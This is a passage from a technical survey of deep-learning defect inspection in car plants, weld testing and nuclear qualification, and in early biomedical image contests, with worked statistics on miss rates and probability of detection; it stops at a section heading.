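Dufek, Hriško and colleagues (2025) observe in *Industrial Computer Vision for Automotive Quality Control* that few publications describe inspection systems at work in car plants. The supplier in Schmidhuber's 2013 note remains unnamed.

Dufek, who works for the Czech car maker Škoda Auto, and his colleagues describe a system at the company, which belongs to Volkswagen. Cameras at the door pre-assembly station photograph each part as it arrives. A network looks for visible defects and checks that workers have fitted the right components, which vary with the model and trim level. The system inspects several million parts a year, and Dufek's team calls its detection reliable. The volume shows that a car plant can run such a system routinely, but it doesn't measure how many defects the system misses.

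*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch, one of the largest parts suppliers, uses in series production in India. It inspects fuel-injector needles, slim metal parts that open and close the flow of fuel. Two cameras each photograph the needle from 18 angles, which gives 36 images. One network outlines defects on the seat, where the needle has to seal. A second network, which is convolutional, classifies the images of the shaft.

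The test used 380 needles, of which 104 were bad. When a needle was rejected for a finding in any single image, the system caught all 104 bad ones but also rejected 159 of the 276 sound ones (57.6%). The number of images per needle helps explain the false rejections. If each image had an independent 2.4% chance of a false alarm, about 58% of sound needles would have at least one.

Krishnaraj and Chopade left the networks as they were and added ten rules from Bosch's existing quality standards. Under these rules, the system ignores marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels. Away from the sealing line, most marks on the lower part of the seat may measure up to 28 by 28 pixels. Near the line, the rules allow only one mark per image, smaller than 18 by 18 pixels. More than five acceptable marks in one image still lead to rejection. With these rules, the system again caught all 104 bad needles, and false rejects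 fell from 159 to 30, or 10.9%. Many of the earlier false rejects were therefore probably real marks that the standard allows.

Catching all 104 bad needles is a good result, but the system's true miss rate could still be almost 3%. More than a quarter of the test needles were bad, a share too high for any working production line. If one needle in a thousand were bad, the system would reject about 109 sound needles for every bad one. Bosch keeps the images and code private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

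### Learning from sound parts alone

Bosch had 104 bad needles for its test, and Audi could draw on presses across a whole group, but a plant that starts making a new part may have no defective examples. It can still photograph plenty of sound parts within a day, and anomaly detection uses only these images. The program learns what sound parts look like and flags anything that differs, including kinds of defect that nobody foresaw. It can also flag harmless differences, such as a smear of oil.

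Roth, Pemula and colleagues at the University of Tübingen and Amazon developed PatchCore, a widely used method of this kind, in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). PatchCore starts with a convolutional network trained to classify the everyday photographs of ImageNet and leaves its weights unchanged. For each image of a sound part, the program reads the maps from two middle layers, because the first layers are too generic and the last ones are too specialised in ImageNet's categories. At each position, the values from all these maps form a list of numbers that describes one patch of the image. The program averages each list with those of the neighbouring positions, so that a slight shift of the part matters less.

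All the lists go into a memory bank. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 of them, so 200 images of sound parts yield 156,800. Most are near-duplicates, and searching them all takes time, so PatchCore keeps a small selection. It repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, which preserves rare but legitimate features such as a stamped part number. In the researchers' tests, keeping 1% of the patches cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and hardly affected accuracy.

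To inspect a new part, the program computes the same kind of list for each patch p and measures the distance to the nearest entry m in the memory bank. The largest of these distances gives the score for the whole image:

s = max over p ( min over m ‖p − m‖ )

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the memory bank held (1, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 2). A new image has two patches, (1, 3) and (7, 6). The first is a distance of 1 from its nearest entry, (1, 2). The second is a distance of 5 from its nearest entry, (4, 2), so the image scores 5, and the program can mark the second patch as suspect. PatchCore also adjusts the score to be higher when the nearest stored patch is itself unusual among sound parts.

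The method depends on a memory bank built only from sound parts. If a scratched part is included, the program may store the scratch as normal and pass similar scratches later. Missing components are also hard to detect. Where a clip is absent, the image may show only bare metal, and the memory bank probably contains plenty of bare metal from elsewhere on the part.

The last step is to choose a threshold. Without defective parts, engineers can base it only on the scores of sound parts that they kept out of the memory bank. If they set it so that 99% of these parts pass, the expected false-alarm rate is 1% as long as conditions stay the same. The miss rate remains unknown until defects turn up.

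### The MVTec benchmarks

Researchers usually compare such methods on MVTec AD, an image collection that the German software company MVTec published in 2019. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) reports that it contains 5,354 images in 15 categories, including screws, zippers, hazelnuts and leather. The 3,629 training images show only items without defects, while the 1,725 test images also show defective ones.

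PatchCore reached an AUC of 99.1% on this test, and a combination of several networks reached 99.6%. At the best threshold, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 images. Roth and colleagues chose that threshold using the test labels, which a plant without known defects would not have. Later methods reached up to 99.9%, according to *Kaputt* (2025). That paper introduces a collection of images of damaged goods from retail logistics, on which the leading methods do much worse.

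Scores this close to 100% no longer show which methods are better, and they also reflect an easy test. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) point out that the makers of many collections damaged the objects by hand in a laboratory. Most recent collections have only four or five types of defect, while a real production line may have more than twenty. Several of the researchers work for Valeo, a French car-parts supplier.

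MVTec responded with a harder collection. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product. Some products are transparent or overlap, some vary a lot even without defects, and some have extremely small defects. One category is sheet metal, which Hugging Face's *MVTec AD 2* page calls the closest public stand-in for images from a fixed camera above reflective metal parts. MVTec keeps the labels for part of the test set secret, so researchers have to submit their results to its server.

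On these images, the best existing methods scored below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective area a method finds while keeping false alarms below a set limit. PatchCore had scored about 93% on the older collection, but the two scores are strictly comparable only if both used the same limit.

The new collection also tests changes in lighting. Lamps age and stray light enters a factory, and a program that has seen only one kind of lighting may take the difference for a defect. For a 2025 competition, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, compared results under the training light with results under a mixture of lights. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is high only when both are. They calculated it for individual pixels at a threshold that each team had to fix in advance:

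| Method | F1, training light | F1, mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| Winning entry | 53.8% | 51.4% |

MSFlow was the best of the older methods under the lighting used in training but lost more than half its score when the lighting varied. PatchCore's score barely changed, but only because it was already very low. That low score may be partly due to a badly placed threshold, which AUC would not reveal.

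The winning team did far better in both conditions, though at 53.8% its program still missed much of the defective area or marked many sound pixels as defective. Four of the five ranked entries built on INP-Former, a newer method that uses transformers. The entries also relied on large images and large pretrained networks, and no team reported how long its program took per image, which a plant would need to know before installing one.

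Even INP-Former is sensitive to lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of it under each light separately. Under one change of light, one version lost 5.1 points of AUC for whole images, which measures how well it identifies defective parts, and 4.3 points of AU-PRO, which measures how well it locates the defects. The other lost only 1.7 points of AUC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO. An engineer who monitored only the pass-or-fail results would not notice the second version's decline in locating defects.

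### A test on car underbodies

In *Anomaly Detection and Localization With State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Models* (2026), Manigrasso, Calandra and colleagues tested PatchCore and three other methods on video from a working car plant. Robots there apply sealant to the underside of the body to keep water out of the joints. The nozzle can clog or drift, which leaves gaps, holes or a bead in the wrong place. A camera on the floor filmed the bodies as they passed overhead, and the researchers extracted views of the front, centre and rear.

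They obtained 345 views with correct sealant and only 15 with real defects. To test the methods on more defects, they made 180 artificial ones with image-editing software, half for validation and half for the final test. These are a limited substitute for real defects because the software did not model how sealant flows or how light falls on it.

On the real defects, PatchCore reached an AUC of 86.6%. This rose to 97.1% when the researchers masked everything except the areas where sealant belongs, because ribs, welds and reflections elsewhere on the body had interfered with detection. With the mask, two of the other methods, SimpleNet and one version of EfficientAD, flagged all 15 real defects. With so few defects in the test, the miss rate in regular production could still be considerable. The remaining misses in the study mostly involved small defects or sealant similar in colour to the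 painted metal.

PatchCore needed 3.33 seconds per image, while the others needed 0.09 to 0.26 seconds. Part of the difference comes from its larger input images. Manigrasso and colleagues preferred a fourth method, MemSeg, for guiding workers to the defect because it was fast and outlined defects more accurately.

The study also shows that a high AUC can accompany many false alarms when defective pixels are rare, as defective parts are. Without the mask, PatchCore had an AUC of 99.7% for individual pixels, but only 24.9% of the pixels it marked were defective.

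### Why a high AUC can still mean many false rejects

The rarity of defects is only part of the reason. A plant also has to use a single threshold, and if it can miss very few defects, that threshold depends on the ones that are hardest to recognise.

Suppose a plant tests a system on 100 defective and 10,000 sound parts. Ninety-five of the defective parts score higher than every sound part. The other five have hairline cracks and score no differently from sound parts. The AUC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which looks excellent and doesn't depend on the threshold. If the plant can tolerate five missed defects, it has no false rejects. If it can tolerate only two, it has to lower the threshold until it catches three of the hairline cracks, which typically means rejecting about half of the sound parts. On a shift that makes 10,000 parts, that is about 5,000 false rejects.

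Baitieva and colleagues therefore measure the share of sound parts that a system passes when it misses 2% of the defective ones. They applied this to 5,000 images of a real product with more than twenty types of defect. The results for four of the eight methods were:

| Method | AUC | Sound parts passed at 2% misses | False rejects per 10,000 sound parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% | 8,350 |
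| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% | 7,240 |
| RD4AD | 84.7% | 20.1% | 7,990 |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% | 7,340 |

PatchCore has the highest AUC of all eight methods but passes fewer sound parts than the other three in the table, so an engineer who chose by AUC would have picked the wrong method. The researchers shrank all images to 256 by 256 pixels for this comparison, which may have erased small defects, so higher-resolution images might give better results. On these figures, PatchCore could save inspectors some work by clearing about a sixth of the sound parts, but they would have to check all the other parts themselves.

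## Weld testing and the number of known flaws needed to prove a detector

If an inspection misses a crack in the weld of a high-pressure pipe, the crack can grow until the pipe bursts and injures people. Plants check such welds by non-destructive testing, methods that look for hidden flaws without cutting the metal. Two of these methods, X-rays and ultrasound, can produce images that a convolutional network can analyze. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. Placed side by side, the echoes from successive probe positions form a picture of a slice through the weld.

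The rules for proving a flaw detector are older than the use of neural networks for this task. According to *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US Department of Defense handbook, a trial should determine the largest crack a system can miss, not the smallest it can find.

### The sample size for a test without misses

The simplest trial uses cracks of a single size. Let m be the miss rate that the tester wants to rule out and n the number of cracks. If a detector misses each crack with probability m, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability (1 − m)^n. Even a poor detector can therefore pass by luck. For 95% confidence, this may happen in at most 5% of trials:

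(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because ln(1 − m) is negative:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 10% the right-hand side is 28.4, so the trial needs 29 cracks. For 1% it is 298.1, so the trial needs 299. When m is small, n is roughly 3 divided by m. A tester who wants to allow one miss has to decide this beforehand and add the probability of exactly one miss, n·m·(1 − m)^(n − 1), to the left-hand side of the first formula. The requirements are then:

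| Miss rate to rule out | Cracks needed, no misses | Cracks needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A trial with 29 cracks also fails many good detectors. A detector that misses only 5% of cracks has a 23% chance of finding all 29.

AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on designing structures that tolerate damage, gives the same figure of 29. It also warns that if a system misses one crack, the tester cannot inspect the same 29 again and count 58 samples, because repeat inspections of the same crack are not independent. Running a network with fixed weights on the same image again adds no evidence, because it produces the same score.

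The two methods described earlier flagged all 15 real sealant defects on car underbodies, but 15 defects are only enough to rule out miss rates above 18%. If one weld in a thousand is cracked, a plant that wanted 299 cracked welds from its own production would first have to examine about 299,000 welds by some other reliable method. The usual alternative is to make cracks on purpose, but realistic ones are expensive.

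### Detection as a function of flaw size

A single miss rate also depends on the mix of flaws in the test, since large cracks are easier to find and a trial with mostly large cracks gives a lower rate. The handbook lists the inability to account for flaw size as a weakness of the ROC curve, the graph from which AUC is calculated. Weld testers therefore estimate the probability of detection as a function of flaw size.

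The data can be as simple as a list of hits and misses. Inspectors or a program examine test pieces with known flaws, and the tester records for each flaw its size a and whether they found it. The usual model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with size:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b0 + b1 · a

Solving for p gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

p(a) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(b0 + b1 · a) ) )

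A computer finds the values of b0 and b1 that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. Suppose these are b0 = −4 and b1 = 2, with a in millimetres. The inspection then finds 12% of cracks 1 millimetre deep, 50% of those 2 millimetres deep and 88% of those 3 millimetres deep. The depth at which it finds 90%, called a90, is (ln 9 + 4) / 2, or about 3.1 millimetres.

This a90 is an estimate from limited data, and about half the time it will be too small. Testers therefore report a90/95, an upper bound that exceeds the true a90 in 95% of similar trials. In their planning, engineers can then treat a90/95 as the size of the largest crack the inspection is likely to miss, though it may still miss up to one in ten cracks of that size.

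For hit-or-miss data, the handbook recommends at least 60 flaws, and at least three times as many places without a flaw to measure false alarms. A trial that records signal strength needs only 40 flaws, because the strength of an echo carries more information than a hit or a miss. Flaws so large that everybody finds them add little information to either kind of trial.

The a90/95 value also depends on the choice of model. In one of the handbook's examples, it is 5.0 millimetres if the model uses crack size and 5.3 if it uses the logarithm of crack size, and the handbook warns against picking whichever model gives the smaller result. Pooling inspections can mislead more seriously. Another example combines inspections of four disks into one average curve with an a90/95 of 3.4 millimetres, but that curve describes none of the four disks. Similarly, a network's average performance over several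 plants could hide a plant where it performs badly.

Cracks of the same size can also differ in how hard they are to find. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks and showed them twice to each of five inspectors. The inspectors differed appreciably, but differences between the cracks had the largest effect on detection. A very tight crack that is easy to see can become invisible when turned a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam. A second inspection from the same angle would then probably miss it again, so a plant cannot assume that two inspections with a 10% miss rate each leave only 1% of cracks undetected. A network also cannot detect a crack that leaves no trace in the image.

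A network has an advantage over people when the trace of a flaw is merely faint. Modern X-ray detectors distinguish about 65,000 grey levels, while an ordinary monitor shows 256. In the simulated weld, differences in thickness alone spanned more than 6,000 levels, while a barely detectable flaw changed the grey level by about 70. If that range were compressed into 256 shades, the flaw would differ from its surroundings by only three. Inspectors have to switch between display settings for thick and thin regions, whereas a network can process the full range at once.

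### Thousands of training images from three cracks

Few laboratories have 60 cracked welds, and training a network takes far more examples than that. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) used three cracks in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*. The Finnish company Trueflaw had made the cracks, which were 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 millimetres deep, beside a weld in a stainless steel pipe. The structure of the metal in such welds creates confusing echoes, so a simple limit on echo strength is of little use for detecting cracks.

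The researchers scanned the pipe with ultrasound and isolated each crack's signal by comparing its data, point by point, with data from a flawless stretch of weld. Software could then erase the crack from the scan and insert its signal elsewhere, weakened when it had to represent a smaller crack. The inserted cracks are called virtual flaws. The researchers used one scan line to generate 20,000 images for training and validation.

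A network trained on such edited images might detect the inserted patch and ignore the crack in it. The researchers therefore also copied flawless stretches of weld from one place to another, so that images without cracks also contained traces of editing. They used a variant of VGG16, a standard convolutional design, with an extra pooling layer in front that keeps the strength of each echo and discards the individual oscillations of the sound wave.

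The network and three experienced inspectors were tested on 200 newly generated images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network found all 86 cracks and raised no false alarms. The inspectors' a90/95 values were 3.0, 2.7 and 5.6 millimetres. The inspector at 5.6 millimetres raised two false alarms, while the one at 3.0 millimetres raised 36, so part of the difference between them may come from how readily they flagged an image.

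Virkkunen and colleagues call the network's performance superhuman and give its a90/95 as 0.9 millimetres, the size of the smallest crack in the test. The researchers could not fit a proper curve to a record without misses, so they added 30 misses of imaginary zero-size cracks to everyone's results. The best participant in an earlier trial with similar images reached about 1 millimetre with fewer than 20 false alarms, so the network's lead over a very good inspector may be small. Test conditions also differed from those in a plant, where inspectors see more than one beam angle but also get tired, and where most of what they inspect has no flaws.

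A larger problem is that, by AFGROW's rule, the test contained only three cracks, which would rule out only miss rates above 63%. If the 86 images counted as 86 different cracks, it would rule out miss rates above 3.4%. Even the 63% limit is too generous, because the training images came from the same three cracks. The test shows that the network can recognise weakened copies of familiar signals at new places in a familiar weld, but not how it would do on a fourth crack. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard for such trials requires 30 cracks, and they do not expect their network to work unchanged on cracks in general.

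### Artificial flaws as substitutes for real ones

In *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (2021), Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues tested whether a network trained on one kind of flaw can find another. Their test piece, a weld between two different metals, contained five cracks of a kind that forms as weld metal solidifies and one notch cut by electric sparks. They also simulated six notches. They made virtual flaws from all of these, then trained the network on some types and tested it on others.

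The network performed well on flaws larger than those in its training images, which is reassuring because large flaws are the dangerous ones. Training on solidification cracks, the notch or the simulated flaws did not work equally well for detecting the other types. The size of the smallest flaw in the training set also affected a90/95. Adding tiny flaws is a risky way to improve it, because a network trained to label invisible flaws as defective may start flagging noise.

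The researchers had scanned only one weld, and when every image showed its full width, the network took a shortcut and memorised that weld's pattern. To prevent this, they cropped the images so that the background varied. A human trainee would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a person knows that the task is to find cracks. Inspectors can learn on crude notches and still recognise real cracks later, but a network learns the task only from its training images.

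Simulated flaws also lack the noise of a real measurement. *GANs and alternative methods of synthetic noise generation for domain adaption* (2023) compares four ways of adding realistic noise to simulated ultrasonic images before training a classifier for real ones. Mean F1 scores ranged from 0.629 to 0.843, with the highest coming from a generative network that learned to convert simulated images into realistic ones. That score is a useful start where real flaws are scarce, but it still leaves many errors for a safety-critical weld.

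Xia and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a well-validated simulation can replace a physical trial in suitable cases because it covers more crack shapes and positions than anyone could afford to manufacture. Their argument is strong for human inspectors, whom they tested, but weaker for a network, which may pick up some regularity in the simulation that people ignore. Artificial flaws are therefore much safer to use in training than in the final test, where a few dozen real cracks not used in training would be far better evidence than thousands of virtual ones.

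### How nuclear plants qualify a network

Nuclear operators have long faced this shortage. ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, publishes guidance on how to show that an inspection is fit for its purpose. An independent panel examines a trial on test pieces with known flaws and a technical justification, a written case that draws on field experience, laboratory studies, computer models and physical reasoning. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) explains that a purely statistical proof is often impractical because it would take too many flaws. With conventional ultrasound, engineers can rely partly on physics instead, arguing that if the method finds the crack that reflects sound worst, it will find the others too.

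That argument is harder to make for a network, because physics doesn't determine which crack will be hardest for the network to detect. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ expects the case for a network to rely more on experiments and notes that the trial may need additional flaws. A type of flaw that was rare in the training data may count as a worst case even if an inspector could easily find it. Using a network therefore increases the need for known flaws, which are already in short supply.

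The 2021 guidance requires developers to freeze the network's weights before qualification. The panel then runs a blind trial on data the developers have never had. It can demand, for instance, that the network find every flaw at or above a target size, and it can include smaller flaws to measure the margin. Developers also have to describe their training data and justify any simulated or virtual flaws.

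ENIQ wants this qualification regardless of how the plant uses the network. If people examine only the areas the network marks, they miss any flaw elsewhere. If they examine everything, with the network marking suspicious places, its output can still sway them. Even a network that checks the finished human analysis can influence the inspectors, although the two are supposed to be independent.

The April 2026 methodology keeps this approach and lists the 2021 guidance among its current recommendations. It also rules out qualification where nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws. A plant could therefore qualify an anomaly detection system for the flaws it can specify, but not for unforeseen ones.

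In June 2025, a network or similar program evaluated data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection for the first time, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The inspection covered the places where tubes pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The announcement, PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), names Trueflaw and the US research institute EPRI as developers and the Swedish Qualification Centre as the body that qualified the system. Trueflaw had also supplied the cracks and the virtual-flaw software for the 2019 experiment. The qualification is stronger evidence than that experiment because a separate body had to accept the case for the system, but it applies only to this type of component.

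In the United States, similar systems were close to passing the official performance tests for the same component in 2025, according to Elen of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. The laboratory was then testing two models from a vendor on welds between different metals. An inspector with the highest level of certification compared each of the models' findings with the known flaws. The laboratory attributes the interest in such systems partly to a looming shortage of certified analysts.

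Engineers need to know a flaw's size as well as its presence to judge whether a component is safe. Sorger, Virkkunen and Söderholm (2025), in *Flaw sizing with plane wave imaging (PWI)*, trained two networks to outline flaw signals in ultrasonic data from a nuclear test block and used the deepest echo from the crack's tip to measure its depth. They describe this as a proof of concept. A plant would have to prove sizing separately, and ENIQ allows certificates that cover detection but not sizing.

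### After a change of equipment, material or supplier

Under the 2026 methodology, a certificate for equipment and procedures can remain valid indefinitely as long as nothing relevant changes. The plant has to submit every technical change to the qualification body, which decides whether the old evidence still applies or more tests are needed. Certificates for inspectors normally expire after a set period. A frozen network counts as equipment, so its certificate has no expiry date, but a retrained version needs a new assessment.

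This conflicts with the regular retraining that Nippon Steel's networks need. ENIQ mentions a possible compromise in which the frozen network does the inspections while a second copy is trained on the new data. The plant ignores the second copy's results until that copy has been qualified separately. The 2021 guidance doesn't cover such schemes in detail. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) on software that marks defects in digital X-ray images likewise covers only systems that stay fixed after qualification.

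A new probe or camera can change the images even if the network stays the same. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* recommends that trials include several sensors, chosen at random from a production lot, so that the measured reliability covers ordinary differences between them. After a replacement, technicians calibrate the system on reference pieces that closely resemble those used in the trial. For equipment whose signal grows with flaw size, they need pieces with flaws of at least two sizes. Technicians can use reference pieces to check that the signal strength is still right, but not to check whether the network will recognise a kind of crack that none of the pieces contains.

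Changes in material can be more serious. Grain size affects the noise in an ultrasonic scan, so under the handbook, test pieces should be made of the same alloy and by the same processes as the real component. Xia and colleagues note that a new study is often needed when the alloy changes, or when a change in the loads on a component produces different cracks. Even with the same alloy, a new supplier might finish a surface on a lathe when the test pieces had a ground surface, and the fine grooves from the lathe may raise the number of false alarms.

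ENIQ suggests watching the false-alarm rate because sound metal is far more common than flaws, so unfamiliar data will probably show up first as extra false alarms. This check is easy and sensible, but it catches only problems that raise the false-alarm rate. If a worn probe sends weaker pulses, the echoes from both cracks and noise shrink, and false alarms may become rarer while misses increase. Regular measurements on a reference piece would reveal that fault.

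Repeatedly comparing the network with human inspectors checks for misses more directly, provided that the inspectors do not know the network's results and also examine welds that it passed. If one weld in a thousand is cracked and the network misses 10% of the cracks, an inspector would have to recheck about 10,000 passed welds to find one miss. A plant could reduce this work by occasionally inserting virtual flaws into the data, although this test would share the limits of virtual flaws described above.

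Later inspections, or cutting up an old component, can also reveal missed flaws. ENIQ asks plants to add these findings to the qualification file and to reassess the inspection if the findings contradict the original evidence. A new trial then needs new flaws because, under the US handbook, the inspectors and the inspection system must not become familiar with the test pieces.

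## Cells and tissue in the contests of 2012 and the same task today

IDSIA, the Lugano laboratory that classified steel defects with ArcelorMittal, also brought convolutional networks into biomedical imaging. In 2012 it used much the same method to win two contests, one on nerve cells and one on breast cancer tissue. Researchers still hold contests on the cancer task, and since 2021 these contests have included images from scanners and tumours absent from the training set.

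### Outlining nerve cells one pixel at a time

To map the connections in a brain, anatomists cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and follow each nerve cell from slice to slice by its membrane, which forms the cell's outline. Other small structures look similar to membranes, and tracing membranes by hand takes far too long for large blocks of tissue.

The organisers of a challenge at the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) supplied 30 slices with hand-traced membranes for training and another 30 with secret labels for testing, each imaged at 512 by 512 pixels. Both sets came from the nerve cord of a single fruit-fly larva, so the results could not show how well a program would work on images from another animal or microscope.

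*Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images* (Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues) describes the winning entry. It labelled each pixel as membrane or not by the patch-by-patch method described above for steel, with square windows 65 or 95 pixels wide. Where a window extended past the edge of the image, the program filled the missing part by mirroring the pixels inside the edge. The deepest network alternated four convolutional layers with four pooling layers, which reduced a 95 by 95 window to 48 maps of 3 by 3 values. Two fully connected layers then computed the scores from these maps.

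Thirty images gave three million training windows, half of them centred on membrane. Windows around neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the training set was less varied than its size suggests. The researchers also randomly mirrored the windows and rotated them by 90 degrees, since a membrane can run in any direction. For three of their four networks, they blurred the outer part of each window and sampled it more coarsely, so that these networks could use a wide area of tissue without processing all its fine detail.

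Training on equal numbers of membrane and other pixels distorted the scores. Only about 18% of the pixels that scored 50% were membrane. A score of 50% means that a window is equally typical of both classes, so the best estimate of the chance of membrane is its overall share, about 20% in whole images. The researchers measured the distortion on ten held-back training slices, fitted a curve and used it to correct all later scores. They then averaged the four networks' scores.

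The organisers used three error measures. Rand error measures how well a program assigns pixels to the right cells, and warping error reflects the number of cells it wrongly splits or merges. Pixel error depends only on how many pixels have the wrong label.

| | Rand error | Warping error (per million) | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.027 | 344 | 0.067 |
| IDSIA | 0.048 | 434 | 0.060 |
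| Best rival on each measure | 0.065 | 525 | 0.065 |
| Simple brightness limit | 0.445 | 15,522 | 0.222 |

IDSIA beat every rival on all three measures but beat the human expert only on pixel error. Cireşan and colleagues call this result superhuman, yet they say pixel error is a poor measure of quality for this task. A one-pixel gap in a membrane can join two cells and ruin the map while hardly changing the pixel error. The scoring helped the programs a little, because the organisers tried nine thresholds on each entry and reported the lowest error.

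### Why pathologists count dividing cells

A fast-growing tumour contains many dividing cells. Under the microscope these cells, called mitotic figures or mitoses, appear as dark clumps without a clear nuclear membrane. Their density is one of the best predictors of how a breast tumour will behave. Drug treatment after surgery can have serious side effects, so doctors reserve it for patients at high risk and use the density of mitoses to help identify them. A miscount can therefore lead to needless treatment or too little treatment.

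A pathologist usually counts the mitoses in two square millimetres of the most active part of the tumour, which takes five to ten minutes. Dying cells, squashed nuclei and specks of debris can resemble mitoses. In *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images*, Veta, van Diest and colleagues (2014) had two pathologists search the same tissue from 23 patients. One marked 1,088 mitoses and the other 1,599, but they agreed on only 649.

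The F1 score expresses this agreement in the same way as a program's accuracy:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of mitoses correctly found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number missed. If one pathologist's marks are treated as the truth and used to score the other's, the F1 score is 2 × 649 / (1,088 + 1,599), or 0.48. The choice of region adds to the disagreement, because pathologists often fail to pick the most active part of the tumour.

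### The mitosis contests of 2012 and 2013

The 2012 contest at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) used only five slides, with ten labelled fields from each. According to the organisers' report, IDSIA's program found 70 of the 100 mitoses in the test fields and made nine false detections. Its F1 score was 0.78, and the runner-up's was 0.72. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, calls this probably the first medical imaging contest won by deep learning. The training and test fields came from the same slides and so had the same staining, which made the test easier.

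Veta and colleagues corrected this in a challenge for the 2013 MICCAI conference on medical image computing by putting 12 patients in the training set and 11 others in the test set. All the slides still came from one hospital in Utrecht and were digitized with the same scanner. Two more pathologists settled the cases on which the first two disagreed.

IDSIA again classified each pixel from the window around it, this time 63 pixels wide. Half of the 20 million training windows showed cells or debris that a simpler program had rated as similar to mitoses, because a random choice would have contained mostly easy background. Another 40% showed random background and 10% showed mitoses. In the test, three networks each processed every image in eight orientations. The program averaged the 24 resulting maps for each image, smoothed the average and marked its peaks as mitoses.

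IDSIA won with an F1 score of 0.611, ahead of a Danish team that used hand-designed features and scored 0.483. No other entry reached 0.35. IDSIA had scored 0.78 the year before. The new patients probably explain part of the drop, but the labels also came from different pathologists.

The organisers called the winning result comparable to the agreement between pathologists, which was 0.566 on the test fields. The two pathologists scored higher against the final labels, at 0.796 and 0.773, but that comparison favours them because their own marks had helped to determine those labels. A single pathologist's true score probably lies between 0.566 and these higher figures.

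The labels were far from certain. Two pathologists later re-examined IDSIA's 208 false detections, mixed with the accepted mitoses. They judged 61 of the false detections to be real mitoses and rejected 154 of the 533 accepted ones. No program could score close to 1 against such labels, and a difference of a few points between two good programs may mean very little.

A single patient supplied 212 of the 533 test mitoses, so the overall score depended heavily on that tumour. IDSIA's program found none of the mitoses in two patients who had few. The organisers had also left out most fields without any mitosis, so the programs had far fewer chances to raise false alarms. Even with the single-pass scanning used for steel, IDSIA's program needed over 12 minutes per field. A slide can contain thousands of fields, and processing 1,000 would have taken more than eight days.

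### U-Net

When a network classifies each pixel from a window around it, a wider window helps it distinguish a membrane from similar structures but needs more pooling, which discards exact positions. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg solved this problem in *U-Net* (2015). Their network takes in a large image at once and produces a score for every pixel. The ISBI membrane images were one of their tests.

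The first half of the network, the contracting path, resembles an ordinary convolutional network. Two convolutional layers process the image, and max-pooling then halves its height and width. Four such rounds reduce an image of 512 by 512 pixels to maps of 32 by 32. Each value in these maps summarises a large area, which helps to determine what is there, but it stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a membrane a few pixels wide could run anywhere in that block.

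The second half, the expanding path, enlarges the maps again in four steps. At each step, learned weights spread every value over a block of two by two, which doubles the height and width. The network then adds the maps of the same size from the contracting path to the stack, and two more convolutional layers combine the two sets. These direct links are called skip connections. They restore the fine detail that pooling had discarded, so the network can combine knowledge of what a structure is with its exact position. A last layer turns the values at each pixel into a score for each class. (The original version also trims the edges, so its output is somewhat smaller than its input.)

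The Freiburg team trained the network on the same 30 slices and made more examples by bending the images slightly, as soft tissue might bend. For images of touching cells, they gave mistakes in the narrow gaps between cells extra weight in the loss, because such mistakes merge cells. On the membrane test, U-Net lowered the warping error from IDSIA's 434 per million to 353. It took less than a second for an image of this size, whereas IDSIA's four networks took at least 20 seconds per image on four graphics processors.

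U-Net needs few labelled images and gives precise outlines, and it became the standard design for outlining organs, tumours and cells. Researchers have also adapted it to find mitoses.

### New scanners

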